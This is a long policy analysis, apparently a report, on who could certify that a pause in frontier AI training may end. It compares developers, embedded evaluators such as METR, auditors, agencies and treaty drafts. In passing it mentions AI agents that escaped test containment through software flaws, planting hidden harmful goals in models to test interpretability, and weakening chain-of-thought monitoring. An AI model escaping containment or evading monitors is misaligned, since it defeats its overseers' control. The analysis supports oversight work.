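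One way to measure progress would be to secretly train harmful goals into some models and ask interpretability researchers to find them. By the 3/n rule, the researchers would have to find about 300 planted goals without missing one to show that they miss fewer than 1%. Even then, planted goals might be easier to find than goals that emerged by accident.

A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than any number of tests. Finke describes a plan that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published in 2023. Researchers would use interpretability to extract the algorithms a network has learned, state the safety requirements formally, and prove that the algorithms meet them. A computer could check the proof, so a rival government would not have to trust the company that wrote it. Such a proof could rule out a harmful output or limit its probability.

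The plan depends on interpretability succeeding first, and nobody can yet extract complete algorithms from a frontier model. It also needs a mathematical definition of harm. Nobody can define helping someone make a weapon as precisely as programmers can define opening an internet connection, since the same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner. Finally, a proof depends on its assumptions, so a proof that a sandbox is secure may not hold if the hardware has a fault.

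It is therefore more realistic to seek proofs about the relatively small programs that confine a model than about the model itself. Such proofs would still be useful, because some of the AI agents OpenAI used to test its defences in September escaped through flaws in ordinary software. But they would show only that one part of the containment works.

### Whether alignment can be finished

Supporters of a pause disagree about whether a developer that produces excellent evidence that its current model is safe should ever be allowed to stop producing such evidence for later models.

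Some treat alignment as a problem that researchers could solve once and for all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, as Finke quotes it, requires an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Finke suggests that experts could list problems whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe AI, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Researchers would then know what they had to finish, though the list might omit a problem that nobody had noticed.

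The best argument for a lasting solution is that the risk of failure accumulates across generations of models. If a safety method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation, it has about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of surviving four. Retesting each generation helps only if the tests catch the failure before the model does serious damage. On this view, researchers need to understand enough about why a method works to know that it will keep working on much stronger models.

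Others think safety will always need upkeep. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, wants AI companies to resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, where redundant systems stop human errors from becoming disasters, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He doesn't think regulation alone would be enough. Safety work at a nuclear plant never ends, because operators must inspect the plant, repair it and train new staff for as long as it runs.

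Altman and Brockman's post also fits this view, because it proposes limits that change as safeguards improve. They add that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If they are right, solving alignment would not by itself justify removing every limit.

The evidence from 2026 seems to favor upkeep. OpenAI had to revise its tests, monitors and containment as its models improved, and it expects chain-of-thought monitoring to keep getting weaker. But upkeep works in aviation partly because investigators can learn from crashes, and they may not get that chance after an AI system escapes human control. So before training resumes, supporters of upkeep still have to show that their checks would catch a failing safeguard in time. A regulator could test this by using the kind of forecaster Chen and colleagues propose and counting how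 many of a new model's failures the forecaster missed.

The two views would give a certifier different jobs. If alignment can be finished, the certifier makes one extremely difficult finding about models nobody has built. Regulators could then end the pause, and the certifier could shut down. A mistaken finding would be dangerous because nobody would still be responsible for catching it.

If alignment needs upkeep, the certifier would approve one training run or one use of a model at a time, and each approval would lapse when the developer made a significant change. These approvals would be easier to justify than a finding that all the safety work is finished, since safety cases and tests that find no problems mostly concern a particular model in a particular setting. But the certifier would need permanent staff, funding and access to the companies, and regulators might relax the pause many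 times without ever ending it.

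## Who could certify completion within one country

If alignment needs upkeep, somebody has to approve each training run for as long as developers keep training. Within one country, the approver could be the developer, an outside evaluator embedded in the company, a licensed private auditor or a government agency. In 2026 the people who knew most about frontier training either worked for the developer or had no power to stop it, while governments had more power but knew much less.

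### The developer

A developer's executives appoint and pay the staff who review its models. Those staff can see everything and usually understand the models better than any outsider, and the company can halt a run as soon as they find a problem. But the executives can overrule them and want to train the next model. In every voluntary halt of 2026, the company itself decided when to restart.

METR had a rare chance to compare one company's self-assessment with its private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's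 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One would expect a company to underestimate how close it is to a threshold, because crossing one can oblige it to do something expensive.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff, but is employed by another organization. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR. In November, OpenAI agreed to be assessed by Apollo Research.

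According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The lack of access to architecture could matter a lot, since OpenAI found that some architectural changes make a model better at reasoning without writing anything down. An evaluator who can't see such a change may not know that monitoring the model's written reasoning has become less reliable.

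Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what the company removed. These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, although it redacted nothing. Other evaluators still have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

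METR is fairly independent financially. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and experts told Reuters that this was a concern. A company that dislikes one evaluator's conclusions can invite another evaluator next time.

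Six people are also very few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. A bigger flaw in the comparison is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the bank orders.

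An evaluator with this much access also becomes a target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a key to public models from METR and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A certifier with details of every developer's training runs would need security about as good as the developers' own.

In May, METR (2026) refused to endorse part of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the section on the danger of a model automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review that took them into account. The refusal led to a better report, but the model it covered, Claude Opus 4.6, was already on sale.

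### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's deepest review so far began before the embedded programme, and Anthropic treats the two as separate, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. The review ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

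The access was unusually good. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency
- figures on training compute and on spending on AI agents
- internal surveys and forecasts
- about 15 interviews with key staff, excluding particularly sensitive topics

METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's own capability index, which combines many benchmark scores. Scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Drawing on other evidence too, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by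 a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

With inside access, METR reached a higher estimate than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae explains that METR's number is higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR sensibly treated these polls as very weak evidence.

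The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison. But automating more research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several times during the review.

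Most readers cannot check any of this. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given others a roadmap for going faster. That fear is reasonable and would apply to almost any certifier's evidence about frontier training.

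METR had no power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. If it objected to a redaction, it could only disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published its review. The company did delay its next pretraining run, but the published review can't have been the cause, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October. METR may have had some influence in private before then.

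METR also could not decide whether Anthropic had broken its own limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the review alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Zvi backs journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would at least let lawmakers see the evidence.

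### Licensed private auditors

A licensed auditor is a private organisation that needs a government's permission to certify AI companies. The government can set standards for the work and take the licence away from auditors that do it badly. Recent laws and proposals contain parts of this arrangement.

Illinois SB 315, passed in 2026, requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Amodei groups it with the transparency laws of California and New York. It would do more for disclosure than for a pause, because developers could keep training without the auditor's approval. A one-year pause beginning in January 2027 would also be over before the audits began.

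Annual audits are also too infrequent to certify individual runs. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that rate it would finish about nine a year, and an annual auditor would examine most of them months after training ended. The auditor could check whether a company follows its procedures but could not decide whether the next run should begin.

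California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, comes closer to certification. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify that developers had adequately reduced the risks of their models, and could withdraw that approval. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm its model caused. A developer that failed certification would lose the protection but could continue training. Developers would probably want the protection enough to seek certification, and for the same reason they would look for the most lenient certifier.

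AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits. It would also set standards for their independence and give people a way to report misconduct. Neither California bill, in its 2025 form, would let an auditor halt a training run.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it in September 2026, and according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It also calls for internal controls and a board committee, so an auditor's warning would at least reach the directors, though they could ignore it.

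Under most of these arrangements the company would choose and pay its auditor, and there is good evidence that this affects what auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

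An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily, perhaps by charging every frontier developer a fee. The checks would be harder to copy, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again but has no comparable measurement of a model's safety. Random assignment would also make little difference with only a handful of qualified organisations to choose from.

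### Government agencies

The European Commission has the strongest standing powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or order its withdrawal. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

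These powers mostly begin too late for a pause in training. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's clearest power is over whether Europeans can use the finished model. Developers also don't need the Commission's approval before launch, so a model stays on sale if the Commission can't reach a decision. The threat of losing the European market could still persuade a developer to fix a problem before finishing a training run.

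The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States are advisers. They have built up expertise, and they test models that developers agree to share and report what they find, but neither can order a developer to stop. If one of them finds a model unsafe, either the developer must choose to act or another part of government must step in. When the US government wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use in June, it had to use export controls.

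In the same month, Amodei proposed a much stronger agency, modelled on the FAA, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He asked for mandatory outside testing of every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen those dangers. Either an agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects would run them. The government could block or deter deployment if it judged the risk unacceptable.

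That proposal would not have given anyone power over training. In November, according to WPXI, he called for a block on training as well as deployment when a model crosses a capability threshold without "corresponding improvements" in its safety and security. An agency with this power could run a pause, because it could refuse to let a developer continue until the developer had done the work. But "corresponding improvements" is as open-ended as the evidence of alignment OpenAI wanted in August. The agency would have to define the term, ideally before any developer applied.

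The certifier would also need people who can tell whether a developer has met the standard, and those people can earn far more at AI companies. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to receive $84 million a year, about a thousandth of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public.

| | Developer | Embedded evaluator | Licensed private auditor | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it | The company | The company chooses; donors pay METR | Usually the company, from an approved list | Government and taxpayers, or a levy on developers |
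| What it can see | Everything | Nearly everything, with exclusions the company sets | What the law or contract specifies | Whatever the law lets it demand; the UK and US institutes rely on consent |
| What it can compel | Any halt, immediately | Nothing | Usually nothing beyond the audit | The EU can restrict sale; Amodei's November proposal would cover training |
| Technical competence | Highest | High, but with few staff | Uneven, in a new profession | Good in the specialist institutes, but hard to retain |
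| What happens if it says no | Executives can overrule it | It publishes, subject to redactions | The company may lose a certificate or legal protection | The developer must comply or go to court, if the agency has the power |

An embedded evaluator and an agency would each supply what the other lacks. The evaluator would gather evidence inside the company and send the agency an unredacted report, and the agency would decide whether training could resume. The public would still see only the redacted version. A statute would have to give the evaluator a right of entry so that the company could not end the arrangement after a bad finding.

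### Certifying too early or too late

A certifier can make two mistakes. It can approve a training run that turns out to be dangerous, or hold back one that would have been safe. Let p be the probability that the run would cause serious harm, H the cost of that harm and D the cost of holding back a safe run. Approving is the better choice on average if

p × H < (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p < D / (D + H)

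If serious harm would be nine times as bad as the delay, the certifier should approve whenever the risk is below 10%. If it would be 999 times as bad, the risk has to be below 0.1%. Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about the decision. Someone who thinks a bad run could end in extinction will set a far lower limit on the risk than someone who mainly expects cyberattacks. An evaluator can estimate the risk, but it has no special authority to decide how much delay a society should accept to avoid the harm. A legislature should set the acceptable risk before anybody knows which company's model it will hold back.

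Approving too late is also easier to undo than approving too early. A certifier that waits too long can still approve the run next month, though the developer loses a month's revenue and users lose whatever the model would have done for them in that time. An early approval may be impossible to reverse if the model escapes or someone steals it. This is a reason to wait, but only while waiting produces information.

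Suppose a month's delay does 1 unit of harm, a dangerous run would do 1,000, and the chance that a run is dangerous is 2%. The expected harm from approving the run is then 20 units. Three more months of testing that would catch half of all dangerous runs would prevent 10 units of expected harm and cause 3, so the testing is worth doing. If the next three months would catch only a tenth of the remaining dangerous runs, they would prevent 1 unit and cause another 3. The certifier should then stop asking for more of the same tests and either approve the run or tell the developer what new work would change its decision.

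Delay can also create safety risks if a less careful rival catches up or a hardware overhang builds. If those risks are large enough, D includes some of the same harms as H, and the case for waiting is weaker.

The burden of proof and the default rule matter most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a certifier reviews 100 proposed runs, of which 10 are dangerous. It correctly clears 60 and rejects 5. It can't tell whether the other 35 are safe, and 5 of those are dangerous. If the default is to let training resume, all 5 go ahead. If the default is to keep training halted, the certifier stops all 5 but also delays 30 safe runs. The stricter default is worth having if allowing one dangerous run is worse than delaying six safe ones.

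METR found it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. That finding would trigger whatever the threshold required if Anthropic had to prove that its models were below it, but not if METR had to prove that they were above it.

### Pressure on the certifier

Industry can capture a certifier without bribing anyone. Most people qualified to judge frontier training have worked for a developer or might want to. The company supplies both the evidence and the explanation of it, and reviewers who spend months in its offices may come to share its view of what is normal. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. A law could also make evaluators wait before taking a job at that company, although this would make recruiting them even harder.

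A developer might also benefit from strict rules. When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* expected new accusations that Anthropic wanted rules that would lock in its dominance. The accusation has some force, because a large company can pay for a compliance department and withstand a long delay more easily than a small one. Limiting mandatory testing to models above a threshold of computing power would exempt most small developers, but it would still cover one trying to join the leaders.

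Political pressure would probably favour restarting. METR, a small nonprofit, published its review two weeks before Anthropic went public in the largest share offering on record. If METR had been able to halt training, it would have had to decide whether to do so just before that offering. A government agency is better placed to withstand such pressure, but it answers to politicians who want growth, tax revenue and a lead over China. The agency's head should therefore have a fixed term, and a minister who overrules a finding should have to do so publicly and in writing.

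Officials also have a reason never to approve anything. Everyone would know who approved a model that caused a disaster, but most of the people who would have benefited from a blocked safe model would never know what they had missed. Amodei describes a similar problem with drugs, which typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that drugs often don't work and have serious safety problems. He wants faster approval for drugs and a new approval process for AI. These positions are compatible if AI is more dangerous than the drugs it helps to invent, but an AI agency would face the same incentives as drug regulators.

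A deadline for each decision would help, provided that missing it did not automatically approve the training run. Otherwise a developer could overwhelm the agency with documents and wait. A missed deadline could instead send the case to a second panel. The agency could also be required to state, with every refusal, what evidence would be enough, so that it could not keep asking for more studies.

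### Who checks the regulator

Critics of a powerful AI regulator object that nobody would check its work. A developer's mistakes can end up in court or in the newspapers, but an agency that reads secret evidence and rules on models that don't exist yet could be wrong for years without anyone noticing, or punish companies that a president dislikes. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and in his June proposal he asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary rulings. The Institute for Progress rejected any recommendation that might create a regulator open to misuse.

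The usual answer is a right of appeal. A court could check whether the agency had followed its own criteria and treated developers alike, which would have helped Anthropic in June. But judges are poorly placed to decide whether a monitor would catch a deceptive model, so they would probably defer to the agency on that question, which matters most. Appeals also tend to challenge refusals rather than approvals, because a company that can't train has the money and the motive to sue, while nobody in particular suffers from a careless approval until something goes wrong. To balance this, the law could let an embedded evaluator appeal against an approval, with training halted until a panel had heard the case.

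Published reasons would let outsiders look for bad arguments even when they can't see the evidence. Readers of METR's heavily redacted review, for example, learned the estimate, the interval, the main doubts and the kinds of data involved, but not most of the evidence METR relied on. An agency could do better by giving the full file to a few cleared reviewers outside the government and publishing whether they agreed.

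Using several reviewers reduces the damage if one is captured or mistaken, but the voting rule changes which mistakes they make. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly clear 10% of dangerous runs and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. If all three must approve, only 0.1% of dangerous runs get through, but 27% of safe runs are rejected. If two votes are enough, both error rates are 2.8%. Real reviewers would do worse because they would share data, methods and often former employers. European regulators' review of the 737 MAX was useful partly because they examined the design themselves instead of relying on the FAA's review.

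A separate body could also test the certifiers by occasionally giving them a model with a hidden fault or a safety case with a deliberate error. It would mix these with sound ones, so that rejecting everything would count against the certifier. The results would give the public a rough error rate for the certifier, which it could not get from redacted reports. A certifier that kept missing planted faults would have to stop approving runs until it knew why.

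## Who could certify completion between countries

A national agency can make a developer accept its finding, but no agency can make the United States or China do so. A certificate that training is safe to resume will therefore bind rival governments only if each of them trusts both the evidence and the body that assessed it. That trust would be hard to establish. If an American agency cleared a training run on evidence as heavily redacted as METR's review of Anthropic, Chinese officials would see their main rival restarting for reasons they could not check.

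Three proposals for an international pause would have different bodies certify that its work was done: two governments, a network of national safety institutes, and a new global agency. All three are much clearer about how training would stop than about who could let it resume.

### A draft agreement led by two governments

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. DeepSeek used about four times as many to train its R1 model, so the limit is well below the frontier. To resume frontier training, the coalition would have to raise the limit or end the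 agreement.

A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and test models. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council would act only if its members agreed, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. It could invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote unless the council made them members.

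The limits on training could change in four ways:

- Ordinary changes. The technical body's director-general proposes a new limit, and either council member can veto it.
- Emergency changes. The director-general can change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.
- Exemptions. The technical body can allow particular activities above the limit, such as safety evaluations or medical technology, if the director-general considers them safe and neither member objects.
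- Amendments. The council can rewrite the agreement by consensus. Other countries may only make recommendations.

The halt therefore ends when Washington and Beijing both want it to end. MIRI's *Summary*, published later, keeps this arrangement and says the council may never have more than these two members.

Requiring consensus makes the limits hard to tighten as well as hard to relax. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If the agreement's restrictions on research failed completely, after three years a training run at the same limit would match one that used 27 times as much computation at the start. The director-general could use the emergency power to lower the limit, but one government could restore it by withholding approval for 30 days. The power also allows the director-general to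 relax limits, which seems like an oversight.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread power much more widely. Its council had 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A majority of those present and voting could approve a new training limit proposed by the director-general. Because the quorum was ten, six countries could have approved a higher limit over the objections of both the United States and China. Oddly, exempting a single kind of activity required a larger majority of two-thirds. Amending the treaty was harder still, because any country could block an amendment.

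Both versions require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but the default rule changed. In the earlier draft, a developer could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline. The November draft requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the training site, even if the site is in a third country such as France.

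### Whether the draft has an exit plan

Scher and colleagues name three main developments that might justify lifting the restrictions: a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. They would also want alignment researchers to have a several-year record of solving the field's problems. World leaders could add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

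None of these conditions appears in the draft's fifteen articles. The agreement has unlimited duration. The council must hold a review conference every three years, but the reviewers don't have to check whether anyone has met the conditions. The two governments could end the halt before anyone had met any of the conditions, or maintain it after developers had met them all.

Critics who would rather keep scaling AI under tight international control object that the draft has no exit plan. Some have run war games in which agreements of this kind often collapsed, so they doubt that a halt could last for decades while researchers look for a way to end it. Defenders reply that the draft creates a governing body that can change the rules, and that this body can use its judgement once developers produce credible safety cases. They think a more specific plan would be guesswork today and that better-informed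 people should decide later.

The critics answer that once the body starts approving larger runs, the world will have the controlled scaling they wanted in the first place, but the ban on AI research will have held back safety research for years. Defenders expect the body to help with this by letting safety researchers apply for more computing power. A panel of independent researchers could check that they needed it.

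The defenders are right that a body with the power to relax the limits is a kind of exit, but a procedure doesn't tell either government what it would have to show the other. If China vetoed a higher limit, American developers would not know whether more testing would help or whether China would reject any evidence. The agreement could require a government that uses its veto to state what would change its mind. The critics' point about research is harder to answer. Exemptions for safety work also need the consent of both governments, so either one could slow the research that would end the pause.

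### Safety institutes or a global agency

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies mainly on national AI safety institutes, such as the UK's, to judge risk. The institutes would set a threshold of computing power and evaluate models above it during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty's member countries would have to ensure that its development stopped. The halt would apply to a single model or training run, so the institutes would not have to declare that alignment research as a whole was finished.

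The treaty has no rule for lifting such a halt. Presumably the halt ends once the institutes no longer find the risk unacceptable, but there is no rule for what happens if the British institute is satisfied and the American one isn't. Such disagreements could be common, because an institute may have the access and security clearance for deep testing only on models from its own country. The others would have to recognise its results. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

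The burden of proof is also unclear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but countries have to stop a model only if the institutes "determine" that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. In most hard cases, the institutes would be neither convinced that the risk is acceptable nor able to determine that it isn't. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

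PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, under a treaty signed by all UN member states. The agency would approve large training runs and, separately, the deployment of models. It would allow training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety could be guaranteed, and these systems would have to be under strong democratic control. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the agency should never approve such training.

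That is the clearest default in the three proposals, but PauseAI gives the least detail about who decides. It does not say who would sit on the agency's board or how they would vote. If the agency took "guaranteed" literally, the voting rule might hardly matter, because nobody could honestly vote yes.

| Proposal | Who judges the evidence | Who lifts the halt, and by what vote | If they cannot decide |
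|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's earlier draft | A technical secretariat | A 15-member council raises limits by majority; ending the treaty needs every country | The training limits stay; smaller runs may go ahead after 30 days without a response |
| MIRI's November 2025 draft | A technical body, plus American and Chinese officials | The United States and China, by consensus | Training stays halted |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National safety institutes | Presumably the institutes; no voting rule | Unclear |
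| PauseAI's agency | The agency | The agency; no voting rule | Training stays halted |

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others to certify countries instead of models. An international organisation would check that each government enforces agreed standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. It is easier for inspectors to tell whether a country has a working regulator than whether a model is safe. But two certified countries could still disagree about a particular training run.

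### Experts or governments

Governments could leave the decision to an expert council like the one Finke describes. He expects governments to disagree with the council sometimes, because they may collectively be more or less cautious than the experts they appointed.

It would help if experts only estimated the risk and governments decided whether to accept it, as within one country. If the experts published their estimate before the vote, a government that voted no would have to explain whether it doubted the estimate or wanted the risk to be lower. Experts who know that governments will act on their estimate may skew it towards the outcome they prefer, but separating the estimate from the decision would at least make the disagreement easier to see.

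Governments would also need a way to choose the experts. If the United States and China each appointed half the panel, its members might vote as their governments wished. A better model is the earlier MIRI draft's rule for surprise inspections, which requires both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. Rival governments could build a list of experts in the same way, before there was any training run to argue about, and draw a panel from it at random for each case. Mutual approval would probably exclude the most outspoken researchers on both sides, including some of those who know the most, but neither government could easily dismiss the panel's finding as the other's work.

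### How a voting rule can end a pause too early or never

Suppose seven countries run a pause together. A and B lead in AI, and C, D, E, F and G are smaller. Each year a panel estimates the chance that the next frontier training run would do serious harm. The estimate is 8% after one year and halves annually until it reaches 0.5% after five. Then research stalls, and it stays there. Each government votes to resume once the estimate falls to the level of risk it accepts:

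- A, which is ahead and losing revenue, accepts 4%.
- C, D and E, which A has promised early access to its models, also accept 4%.
- B and F accept 1%.
- G, which fears extinction and expects little benefit, accepts 0.1%.

| Rule for resuming | Votes needed | When the pause ends | Estimated risk at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any country may resume alone | 1 | After two years | 4% |
| Simple majority | 4 of 7 | After two years | 4% |
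| Two-thirds majority | 5 of 7 | After four years | 1% |
| Both leading countries agree | A and B | After four years | 1% |
| Unanimity | 7 of 7 | Never | – |

If serious harm would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe run, the break-even risk is 1%, and the pause should end after four years. Under simple majority it ends after two years, when the risk is still 4%. Under unanimity it never ends, because G is waiting for a level of safety that the research doesn't reach.

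A two-thirds majority and an agreement between the leaders both work here, but either can fail if circumstances change slightly. If A offers F cheap chips in return for its vote, A has five votes after two years, and the two-thirds rule ends the pause early too. The leaders' rule would prevent this because B could still refuse. But if B notices that the halt is helping it catch up, it can claim to accept only 0.1%, and under the leaders' rule the pause never ends. The two-thirds rule would still end it on time with the votes of A, C, D, E and F, if B accepted being outvoted.

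A leading power probably wouldn't accept that, which is a good reason for the veto in MIRI's November draft. No agreement can work without both countries, and Scher and colleagues argue that it can adapt faster if few parties have to approve changes. But the veto leaves smaller countries unprotected if both leaders become impatient. If a recession led B to accept 4% as well, the pause would end after two years under the leaders' rule. Requiring the consent of four of the five smaller countries would delay the restart until F was satisfied, after four years. This would not help if a leader refused to approve anything.

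### Whether one country may resume alone

Voting rules matter only if a country that loses the vote stays in the pause. In the example, if countries had the right to resume without the others' agreement, A could restart after two years, and B would have a strong reason to follow.

MIRI's draft lets a country leave but is meant to stop it from resuming training. The country must give 12 months' notice, compared with four months in Finke's agreement. During that time, it must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, under control the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The remaining members could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence, using military force as a last resort.

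These terms might restrain a small country. It's hard to imagine the United States giving up its chips because China insisted, or either country bombing the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the nuclear treaty. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft:

- switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters
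- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences
- placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew

Licences would suit a pause that ends in stages, because chips could block a larger training run until several governments had approved it. But a government able to withhold a licence could also disable its rival's existing AI services during an unrelated dispute. Each country would therefore have to trust the other not to disrupt part of its economy, even before it trusted the other's safety tests.

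The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves enforcement to each country, so a government could let its developers continue after foreign institutes objected. Other governments could protest or impose sanctions, but they would have no direct way to stop the training.

### Sharing evidence without sharing the model

A government will want to see how its rival's model works before agreeing to a restart, and the rival will want to reveal as little as possible. MIRI's draft is meant to satisfy both. Developers must give the technical body access to their training code and data before any run above 10²² operations, but the body's staff can review sensitive material at the training site, with a log of who saw what. Inspectors may not take data away. When the technical body tests a finished model, other governments may learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results, but they get access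 to the model only if its owner agrees.

The agency in the earlier version would have kept information about a declared run confidential unless it found a violation. Under the November draft, the technical body shares that information with the American and Chinese governments so that they can make their own checks. This makes the evidence easier to trust but much harder to keep secret. Developers in each country would have to assume that the other country's officials might learn how they train their models.

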